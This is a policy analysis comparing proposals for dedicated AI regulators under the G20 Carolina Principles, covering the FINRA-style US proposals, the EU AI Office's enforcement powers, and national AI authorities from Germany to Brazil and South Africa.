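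Within days, the idea had the support of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear what tests the plan would require, who would pay for them, or what the SEC would do.

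Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three executives' proposals. The table adds the Treasury's and Cato's.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A federal agency | Yes, from the first day |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Not at first, but later a model would have to pass to enter the US market |
| Altman | A US-led international forum | Indirectly, by refusing certification and with it access to markets |
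| Bessent | An independent body reporting to the SEC | Undecided |
| Cato Institute | Several private evaluators under existing agencies | Only with a government agency's decision or prompt review |

Sacks at first favoured the FINRA idea. In July he said it had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Around the same time, he blamed the success of a new Chinese model on America "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for government approval of models. The two remarks are consistent if he objected to government licensing.

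Sacks's speech to the G20 ministers on 1 September is harder to reconcile with those remarks. Axios reported that he opposed any new regulatory body for AI, and an AI version of FINRA would be one. He may have meant only government bodies, or he may have changed his mind over the summer.

### How such a body would work

The proposals from Hassabis and the Treasury left out most of the details. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, filled many of them in. His version would work roughly as follows:

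1. Congress requires frontier developers to join. At first this means any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models on the market have reached. A single chip performing a million billion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many.
2. The members elect some of the board, but independent governors outnumber them by two or three. FINRA's own board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.
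3. Technical staff write the rules, such as which safety tests a model has to pass. A rule takes effect only when a supervising government agency approves it. If the body stalls, the agency can set a deadline and then write the rule itself.
4. A developer has to put each model through the tests before deploying it, even if only its own staff will use it. Separate enforcement staff audit the developer's work, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release.
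5. If a developer disputes a violation, the two sides try to settle. Failing that, the case goes to a formal decision, which the developer can appeal to the board, then the agency, then a federal court.
6. The body handles lighter penalties, such as extra testing. The agency concentrates on major violations and can suspend a model or impose a large fine.

A levy on companies that sell computing power would pay for all this. Thomas estimated that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, more than Congress lets the civil service pay.

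The fourth step matters for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Thomas's rules cover models that only the developer uses, so the body he proposes would have had clear responsibility for overseeing models in internal testing. Hassabis's plan centres on a review in the 30 days before release, which could come too late for a model that causes trouble in the laboratory.

Thomas also disagreed with the Treasury about who the supervisor should be. The SEC has long overseen such bodies, but it lacks the technical experts and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological weapons. He preferred to build a new supervisor around CAISI, though Kahn reported that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months.

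### Conflicts of interest and constitutional limits

A regulator that depends on an industry for money may go easy on it. Kahn described several such complaints about FINRA. Its former head of enforcement thought its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* drew a comparison with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

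Thomas's main replies are that the board would have an independent majority and that the levy would spread the cost beyond the developers. He added that developers want to see their rivals scrutinised, so at least one of them will usually favour enforcing any given rule. This seems right for rules that hurt one company more than another, but less so for a rule that slows all of them down, since they would all gain from weak enforcement. In the CFR article, three experts proposed a stricter arrangement, in which industry could pay for shared testing equipment but none of its money should fund decisions about what counts as safe.

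The constitutional objections are specific to the United States. Congress cannot give a private group coercive power without government supervision. At an early stage of *Alpine Securities*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have at least as much power over a company as FINRA has over its members. According to Cato's article, each approval and appeal that satisfies the courts makes the body slower and more like the federal agency it was supposed to improve on.

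Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, went further and argued that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. In Morgan's view, people who enforce federal law must be officers appointed through the process in the Constitution, usually with the Senate's consent, and FINRA's staff are not. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, had made the same argument to a court a few weeks earlier.

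Supporters can answer that FINRA has operated for years under SEC supervision, and that courts have accepted private regulators that remain subordinate to public officials. Thomas designed the agency's power to approve rules with those rulings in mind. But he also wanted a board that the president could not dismiss, because presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Morgan objects to that independence. Thomas's design is a reasonable response to the case law so far, but a stricter Supreme Court could reject it.

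### From the stalled order to December

Officials had circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models, but the order stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Axios reported during the Chapel Hill meeting that officials were still debating the idea. Thomas thought the president could sponsor a voluntary body and use government contracts to encourage companies to follow its standards, but compulsory membership would need a law.

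The administration also completed, reportedly in early August, the voluntary review framework that Trump had ordered in June, but it kept the framework secret. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute relies on developers to let it test their models. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

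Meanwhile, officials tried other arrangements. Technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House on 29 September, the day before news of the FTC investigation, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. A task force can coordinate agencies, but a president cannot give it new powers over companies without Congress.

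Two rival plans went well beyond the Treasury's. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to a November article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called for a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators inside the companies. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

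Neither plan had become law by early December, and the administration had not publicly revived the FINRA-style order. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. In the last days before the G20 summit, the United States therefore had a secret review process and no specialised regulator.

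### Was Washington asking others to forgo what it was considering?

An AI version of FINRA would be the kind of new regulatory organisation that US officials had asked other members not to set up.

US officials could reply that FINRA is private, and that the White House's March recommendations to Congress objected only to a new *federal* rule-making body. The distinction has some legal importance but would mean little to a developer. If a model had to pass the body's tests before entering the US market, a company that failed would be in the same position as if a federal agency had rejected it. The administration never adopted the plan, but other governments might also want to consider a new body before deciding against it.

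Washington has a better defence in the adopted text than in its officials' statements. A body that tested a handful of frontier models for dangers no sectoral regulator covers would fill a gap under clause III.2. It would also pass the three-question test for new AI rules, as long as it left hospital software and credit scores to the regulators that already handle them. Other G20 members can defend narrow bodies of their own on the same grounds.

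The events of June weaken the case a US official might make that other countries do not need one because most of the leading developers are American and a single good test should be enough. People abroad lost access to two models overnight because of a US Commerce Department decision in which their governments had no part. Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to follow the American body's rules without a vote. The CFR experts doubted that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would readily accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

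The way the United States actually reviewed models is harder to defend under the Principles than the body it was considering. In clause III.3, the G20 ministers wanted the regulatory pathway for a new technology to be "clear, stable, transparent, evidence-based, and predictable". The public cannot read the review framework, so it is not transparent. Anthropic could hardly have predicted the letter of 12 June, because the order issued ten days earlier expressly barred its use to create a licensing requirement.

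## What changes for members that already have AI-specific authorities?

The Carolina Principles change nothing in law for members that already have AI-specific authorities. The G20 ministers do not ask any member to close an AI authority, cut its staff or reduce its powers. They come closest in clause III.5, on updating outdated requirements, but an authority can update its requirements without losing powers.

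For some members, binding law limits what the Carolina Principles can change. Germany, France and Italy have their own seats in the G20, but as EU countries they must also follow the AI Act, which required each of them to appoint enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may start infringement proceedings against a country that has not done so. A government persuaded by the American case at Chapel Hill would still be bound by this requirement.

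The Principles could still come up in arguments over an authority's budget or its next set of rules. Most existing arrangements depart from them less than American critics of Europe imply. Several governments gave AI oversight to bodies they already had, and the EU leaves much of the enforcement of its AI law to the supervisors of medical devices, banks and other fields. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which does a job that no sectoral regulator was doing.

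### The AI Office and its powers over models

The European Commission created the AI Office as one of its own departments, not as a separate agency. The office alone supervises companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU.

All of these companies have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Those with the most advanced models must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

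The duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the office could not punish anyone for ignoring them. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discussed safety practices with the developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to do much more. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can now:

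- demand information from a developer
- get access to a model in order to test it
- require the developer to reduce a risk
- have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled
- impose fines

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The office prefers dialogue and reserves these powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

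A developer does not need the office's permission to release a model. In that respect the EU is less restrictive than the US Commerce Department was in June, when it made Anthropic apply for a licence. Developers in the EU can also read the rules in advance.

The EU AI Office has strong powers but few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A panel of 60 independent scientists helps by advising the office, but it cannot run investigations.

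Most of this work fits clause III.2 well, since it fills the gap that sectoral regulators leave in the testing and security of powerful models. The copyright duties are more open to challenge as the kind of duplication that III.2 warns against, because the EU already had copyright law. But the duty to publish a summary of training material arguably makes an existing right usable, since a novelist can hardly sue over the use of her book if she can't find out whether a developer used it. The summary gives her a starting point, though its usefulness depends on how detailed it is.

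### What the Commission asked the companies

The office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know. Some reports, including The Next Web's, date the requests to 1 September, the opening day of the Chapel Hill meeting. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests that day, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

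Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave the fullest account in an interview with Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. She described two sets of questions.

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some.

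The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

The requests are a preliminary step and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Euractiv reported that companies have a legal duty to answer, but the Commission can fine a company for not answering only after sending a second request.

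The Commission sent the letters before the ministers met, so the letters are poor evidence of how the EU understood the Principles. The Commission's later conduct is better evidence. By mid-October it had published draft procedural rules for AI Office investigations, which would keep companies from simply waiting for a slow investigation to expire. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the office can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

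In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same issue describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves and wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Because the evaluation unit has so few staff, the lack of that capacity is probably a bigger obstacle to enforcement than anything in the Carolina Principles.

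### Where the EU uses existing supervisors

The AI Act applies general rules to risky AI in every field, but the EU did not create new enforcers for a large part of them. *Article 74*, as published by the European Commission, assigns enforcement by default to authorities that already know the field.

In each country, the authority that already checks medical devices on the market also checks whether the tool that reads chest X-rays complies with the AI Act. If device law has its own procedure for dealing with an unsafe product, and that procedure protects patients equally well, the authority uses it instead of the one in the AI Act. If a bank uses an AI model to score loan applicants, the bank's financial supervisor is responsible. For AI in policing, border control and the courts, countries must choose their data protection authority or a body that meets the same legal conditions.

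These are defaults, and a government can choose another authority for products or finance if it ensures that the two authorities coordinate. Whichever authority is responsible gets powers that many British and American regulators lack. It can examine a developer's documentation and training data, and also the source code if other checks have not settled the matter. The US credit union regulator would gain a good deal from such a rule, because it cannot examine the firms that sell credit models to the lenders it oversees.

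So the EU keeps the expertise that the ministers praised in clause III.1. Its rules depart from III.1, though, because the maker of the X-ray tool will have to meet general AI requirements on top of device law. The dispute under III.2 is over whether those requirements fill gaps or repeat existing ones, and it would be the same if no EU country had founded an AI agency.

If one company makes both the general chatbot that patients use to interpret their own X-rays and the model behind it, the AI Office supervises both. The office can check that the chatbot tells users they are talking to a machine, and that the developer has addressed the model's large-scale risks. It probably could not demand proof that the chatbot reads X-rays accurately, because the maker does not sell it for diagnosis. Despite its breadth, the AI Act seems to leave much of the problem of accuracy to consumer and liability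 law.

### The amendment of July 2026

In July 2026 the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) changed the EU's AI Act. It is best known for postponing the duties for high-risk AI, such as record-keeping, human oversight and proof of accuracy.

| High-risk AI | Example | Start of duties before the amendment | Start of duties now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in sensitive fields | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
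| AI in products that already need safety checks | The X-ray tool | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Enforcement of the Act's outright bans also began that day, along with new duties to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Full enforcement for high-risk systems did not begin then, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives both later dates. Some press reports that summer missed the delay. Three weeks after 2 August, Mills (2026) wrote in *EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026* that full enforcement for high-risk systems had begun.

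The confusion is understandable, because the amendment appeared nine days before the date that makers of hiring software had been preparing for. It was published in the EU's official journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to the fact that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities. Neither reason involved the G20. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it almost two months before the Chapel Hill meeting.

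The amendment also changed who does what, in some cases bringing the EU closer to clause III.1 and in others moving it further away. Lawmakers moved machinery to what they called "a sectoral approach", so most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to an AI-controlled factory robot. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the law on machinery, to apply by August 2028. For certain other products, including medical devices, the Commission may waive individual AI Act requirements where product law already protects people equally well. The maker of the X-ray tool could then prove its accuracy only once. This is close to what the ministers later recommended in III.2, except that they did not insist on an equal level of protection.

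Other changes concentrate power in the AI Office in Brussels. The office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. It is also responsible for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A national authority that suspects one of these companies of breaking the law must ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office has four months to say whether it will act.

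The exceptions follow the sectoral pattern. The office does not take over AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure or the courts, or the systems that banks provide under financial supervision. A developer that turned its general model into a certified device for reading X-rays would answer to the medical authority for that device.

Lawmakers also added a rule to the Act. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that are made to produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, or that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. The ban is a good test of clause III.2 because such images may already break criminal law, as the European Parliament and Council of the EU acknowledged. But criminal law mostly works against the person who makes or spreads an image. The ban fills a gap, in the ordinary sense of the word, by also covering the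 company that sells the tool, before anyone has used it.

### Germany, France, Italy and Spain

The AI Act requires each EU country to have at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks systems on sale and can order a company to fix or withdraw them. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that test and certify products. One of the market surveillance authorities also acts as the country's single point of contact. The Act leaves the choice of bodies almost entirely to the governments, so a country can comply without creating a new agency.

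Most countries were late in naming their authorities. In March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). On 17 June, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries apply the Act, counted nine countries that had named both kinds of authority, 12 that had done so only in part, and six that had named none.

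Germany chose the Federal Network Agency, or Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. The cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026, but in mid-June the bill still had to pass both houses of parliament. The agency's *Single Point of Contact* page describes the German contact point as the only one for the Commission and its counterparts in other countries.

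France planned to divide the work among existing authorities, each of which would add AI to its current field. The directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control would coordinate them. This plan also depended on a bill that had not passed by June.

Italy was faster, designating two existing agencies under a law in force since October 2025. Its National Cybersecurity Agency is the market surveillance authority and contact point, and the Agency for Digital Italy is the notifying authority.

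Spain, a permanent guest at G20 meetings, is the only one of the four countries that built a new agency. Its AI supervisory agency, founded in 2023, is the contact point and shares market surveillance with sectoral authorities. In June the Future of Life Institute still classed Spain as partly ready because its notifying authority depended on a draft law. Italy, which used two existing agencies, had by then reached full compliance.

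That is some evidence for the American view that existing bodies can start sooner, but a comparison of two countries does not prove much. Germany and France also chose existing bodies, and they were behind Italy.

An existing body is not always a sectoral one in the sense of clause III.1, either. The Bundesnetzagentur knows a lot about power grids and mobile networks but much less about how employers choose between job applicants, so it starts with little more relevant experience for supervising hiring software than Spain's new agency. Its lawyers, inspectors and working organisation are useful, but they are not specific to any subject. France's plan is the closest of the four to III.1, provided that its many authorities can each find people who understand AI.

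### South Korea, China, Saudi Arabia and Japan

South Korea has a general AI law like the EU's, but an existing ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT, enforces it. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI, and have extra duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of the largest models must also assess and manage safety risks. The ministry can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct a violation.

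The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size would hardly affect a large developer, though an order to stop would harm it.

The Act also limits duplication by treating a company that has already taken equivalent measures under another law, such as the one on medical devices, as having complied with the corresponding duties for high-impact AI. One drawback is that the same ministry also promotes the industry, as its minister did in Chapel Hill. A separate authority would not have that conflict, but it would be more likely to duplicate other regulators' work.

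In China, the main authority is the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which long predates generative AI. It issued the country's rules on generative AI services in 2023 with six other government departments. A provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, a developer needs the regulator's clearance before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The other departments keep authority over their own fields, and the rules do not cover a hospital that uses a generative model only internally.

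China fits the preference for existing regulators better than the EU does, but it has stricter rules for releasing AI products. An American developer can launch a chatbot without permission in Spain, which has a dedicated AI agency, but would need permission in China, which does not have one. Governments that avoid creating new agencies will not necessarily end up with lighter rules.

Saudi Arabia's king created the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority by royal order in 2019. It is only partly a regulator, since it also leads the national strategy on data and AI and runs government data systems. Its power to punish companies comes mainly from the personal data protection law, which allows fines of up to 5 million riyals (about US$1.3 million). The AI ethics principles it issued in 2023 were voluntary. The Saudi Food and Drug Authority decides whether a tool like the X-ray reader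 may go on sale, and the central bank supervises the banks.

Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters, set up in 2025 under the AI Promotion Act, is a coordinating body. The prime minister leads it, and all the cabinet ministers belong to it. It draws up the national AI plan. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but the Act contains no fines. Ministries continue to enforce the laws for their own sectors.

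### The bodies side by side

| Member or guest | Body | Main powers over AI | New or existing | Relation to sectoral regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | Demand information, test models, order withdrawal, impose fines | New, within the Commission | Supervises general-purpose models itself and leaves most regulated products and finance to others |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency (under a bill) | Check AI systems on sale and order corrections | Existing | Product and financial supervisors keep their fields by default |
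| France | Several authorities, with the consumer directorate coordinating (under a bill) | The same, each in its own field | Existing | They are largely the sectoral regulators |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency and Agency for Digital Italy | Market checks by the first, approval of certifiers by the second | Existing | Product and financial supervisors keep their fields by default |
| Spain (guest) | AI supervisory agency | Market checks and enforcement | New in 2023 | Shares supervision with sectoral authorities |
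| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Inspect, order a halt or correction, impose small fines | Existing, with a new law | Accepts equivalent measures under other laws |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Assess and register public services before launch | Existing, with new rules | Shares the rules with other departments |
| Saudi Arabia | Data and AI Authority | Enforce data protection law, set AI policy | New in 2019 | Health and banking regulators keep their powers |
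| Japan | AI Strategic Headquarters | Plan and coordinate, without fines | New in 2025 | Depends on the ministries to enforce |

### Which of them would need a defence under clause III.2?

Strictly, III.2 does not apply to these nine arrangements, because the ministers wrote it about "any new regulation" and all nine rest on laws, bills or decisions that are older than the Principles. The White House official's call for no new regulatory organisations also comes too late for an authority that already exists.

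A critic could still apply the gap test to these members. Japan's headquarters would pass easily because it makes no binding rules, so it can't make companies comply twice. China would have to justify its rules on generative AI, but not a new regulator, since it didn't create one. Saudi Arabia could point out that its authority's strongest powers come from data protection, an ordinary field of law that applies in every sector.

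The AI Office would need to be justified, and there is a good case for its work on models. Its newer responsibility for AI in large online platforms is somewhat harder to justify, because the EU already had a law on the risks of such platforms, the Digital Services Act. But the Commission enforces both that law and the AI Act, so a company doesn't face two rival institutions. Under the July amendment, the officials involved must also take account of fines a company has already received for the same conduct.

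Spain and South Korea have the most to justify, because they apply general AI duties in fields that already have regulators. For loans and medical devices, a critic could fairly ask what the extra duties add. The duties are easier to defend in hiring, because employers do not usually need a licence and the bodies that enforce discrimination law are often small, like Britain's equality commission, whose budget is frozen. A duty to test hiring software before using it would also give applicants some protection that a lawsuit after a rejection does not. Because the case for an AI authority is stronger for some of its tasks than for others, a government would do well to defend each task separately.

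These governments could avoid the trouble by arguing that any authority founded before September 2026 is now part of the existing framework, since the ministers set no cut-off date. The AI Act would then be one of the laws that later rules should not duplicate. Under III.3, a regulatory pathway should also stay stable and predictable for those who rely on it. Companies have spent money preparing for the AI Act, and abolishing the AI Office would leave them with less certainty.

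The ministers chose wording that treats old and new regulation differently, as most legal systems do. An opponent could object that this rewards whoever legislated first, since nobody may question an agency founded in August 2026, while an identical one founded that October has to prove its worth. The objection has some force as a matter of fairness, but III.5 weakens it by still allowing anyone to argue that an old requirement has become outdated.

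The argument has two limits. It does not help under clause III.1, which prefers *sector-specific* frameworks, because a general AI law does not become sector-specific with age. It also does not cover every rule that an existing authority writes in future. If the AI Office or the Korean ministry adopts a new duty in 2027, that duty is new regulation even though the authority already existed.

The EU's high-risk duties are harder to classify, because lawmakers adopted them in 2024 but no employer or hospital will have to comply before December 2027. It is more reasonable to treat them as existing law with a late starting date than as new law, as a critic might, since the text has been public for years and companies can plan for it. But the EU postponed the original date nine days before it arrived, which will make it harder to convince anyone that the next one is settled.

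## What changes for members that are planning an AI authority?

The Carolina Principles matter more to a government that is still planning an AI authority than to one that already has one. Clause III.2 applies to "any new regulation", which includes a bill that has not yet passed, so the bill's supporters should be ready to show which gap it fills. If they can't, the Principles do not stop the bill from passing.

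Few members were planning an AI authority in late 2026. Brazil had the only advanced plan, and it relied on an existing regulator. South Africa wanted several new bodies but had withdrawn its draft policy. Before the ministers met in Chapel Hill, Britain, Canada, India and Australia had chosen not to have a general AI regulator.

### Who had a plan, and who had decided against one

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023, a general law on AI, on 10 December 2024. It passed by voice vote, and three senators declared their opposition, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), an article by a Brazilian law firm, incorrectly calls the vote unanimous.

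The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The Chamber's president had agreed to a vote on 27 May 2026, but it didn't take place. In June he said the deputy in charge of the bill was still writing his report and that a vote depended on agreement with the Senate (Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026)). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would wait until after the October elections. There is no sign that the Chamber had voted by early December. The latest official texts are therefore the Senate's version and a companion bill that the government sent to Congress in December 2025.

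South Africa's cabinet approved a draft AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April. The draft proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an insurance fund modelled on the one for road accidents, according to acts.co.za's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026). BusinessDay, citing Reuters, also listed an AI Regulatory Authority. Later in April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said he was withdrawing the draft because at least six of its 67 sources did not exist and an AI tool had apparently generated them. An official notice withdrew the whole draft on 12 June, ITWeb (2026) reported.

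South Africa probably hasn't given up the idea of an AI authority. The department had described even the April text as a "work-in-progress", as quoted in UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The law firm Fasken expected in *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026) that the general direction would survive, because the policy framework of August 2024 still stands. By June the department had appointed a seven-member expert panel, according to Ndzendze's *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation* (2026).

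South Africa has not agreed to the Principles, so III.2 does not require it to justify its plans. If it applied the gap test anyway, the insurance fund would be the easiest part to defend, because a person harmed by an AI system may be unable to prove which company was at fault. South Africa would need to explain more clearly what the commission, the board and the regulatory authority would each do that the others, and the country's existing regulators, would not.

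The decisions against a new regulator are mostly older than the Principles:

- **Canada:** Bill C-27, which would have created an AI and Data Commissioner, lapsed in January 2025, and the AI minister did not plan to revive that part.
- **India:** The government's AI guidelines of November 2025 recommended a group of ministries and regulators to coordinate policy, with a safety institute to test systems.
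- **Australia:** The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators, and the government dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory rules on high-risk AI.
- **United Kingdom:** Ministers still preferred existing regulators in June 2026, and the parliamentary committee that wants a single AI regulator cannot create one.

All four have also set up or planned a testing institute. Even the governments closest to the American position seem to have thought existing regulators needed some outside technical help.

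### What Brazil's two bills would set up

Both bills make the ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, the central body. The government sent the companion bill partly because, under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws on how the federal executive is organised. Marques Junior (2025) reproduced the bill's text and the ministers' memo explaining it in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, a notice for the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers.

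The companion bill would create a national system for governing AI with the following parts:

1. The ANPD would write general rules that bind everyone, for example on how to report serious incidents and how to assess an algorithm's impact on people.
2. Existing sectoral regulators would write the specific rules for their own fields, inspect companies and punish violations.
3. The ANPD would also be the "residual regulator", with full powers over AI in any activity that has no sectoral regulator.
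4. A new council, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD, would set national policy and approve strategic guidelines for the regulators.
5. Two advisory committees, one of experts and one of companies and civil society, would comment on the others' work.

In their memo, the ministers stressed that the bill gives powers to existing sectoral authorities "without creating new ones". The council would be new, but it could not inspect or fine companies. The ANPD would act as a coordinating body in most sectors and as a dedicated AI authority in the rest.

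The best argument for this design is in Palma (2025), *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion that Data Privacy Brasil commissioned from a law professor. She thought a single "super agency" was unworkable because AI in Brazil monitors dams, analyses medical tests and controls motorway traffic, and no single body could have the knowledge or budget to regulate all of that well. It would also be an attractive target for regulatory capture. But she thought a network of regulators needed one member to coordinate the others, write the common minimum rules and act where no regulator exists.

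### Which of these tasks does someone already perform?

For a good deal of AI in Brazil, an existing framework already fits, which settles the first of the test's three questions. The health surveillance agency, Anvisa, regulates medical software, so it already covers the tool that reads chest X-rays. Other regulators have written rules for AI while Congress delayed, as TozziniFreire describes:

- The Federal Council of Medicine, which regulates doctors, adopted a resolution in February 2026 that leaves final decisions to the doctor and forbids AI systems to communicate a diagnosis directly to a patient.
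- Anatel, the telecoms regulator, made eight principles for AI, including non-discrimination and explainability, binding on the companies it oversees in April 2025.
- The securities commission created a division in July 2026 whose work includes guidelines on advanced computing.

The electoral court has imposed its own requirements on AI for the 2026 campaign, according to Startupi. The ANPD has acted under data protection law. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, then lifted the order a few weeks later, after Meta agreed to changes. Since March 2026 the ANPD has supervised a sandbox with three companies, whose products secure AI agents, manage railways and assist doctors.

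There are gaps in other areas, such as hiring. A Brazilian company might use software that ranks job applicants and marks down women who have taken time out of work. An applicant can ask for a review if the decision was fully automated, but the law does not guarantee a human reviewer, because the president vetoed that requirement in 2019. Labour prosecutors could sue if they learned of the problem, but nobody routinely checks such software before employers use it, and most applicants will never find out how it ranked them.

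Existing regulators also have a gap in their authority over general-purpose models. The ANPD could act against Meta because the training data included personal information. It would have no such basis for acting against a model that was dangerous because of its capabilities in hacking or biology.

### Do the new powers stop at the gap?

The residual power fits clause III.2 well because it applies only where no sectoral regulator has authority. The ANPD could check the hiring software but would leave the X-ray tool to Anvisa. In the Senate's version, the developer of a high-risk system would have to assess its impact on people, and the sectoral regulator would receive that assessment. The X-ray maker would have to prepare a second document but would still deal with one regulator. Sectoral regulators could also relax or waive duties that made no sense in their field.

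It is less certain where the ANPD's residual power would end, because the government would decide by decree which bodies count as sectoral authorities. If the decree listed the labour ministry, the ministry might regulate the hiring software; otherwise the ANPD might. A single decree could move oversight of a large part of the economy from one regulator to another.

A patient who shows her X-ray to a general chatbot could end up protected by neither Anvisa nor the ANPD. Anvisa might decide that the chatbot is not a medical device, while the ANPD might decline the case because health already has a regulator. The medical council's ban would not help much, since its powers are mainly over doctors. Palma expected conflicts in which two authorities both claim a case or both decline it, and recommended ways to resolve them, from an informal conversation to a decision by a qualified third party.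 Congress could settle this one by letting the ANPD act whenever a sectoral regulator declines.

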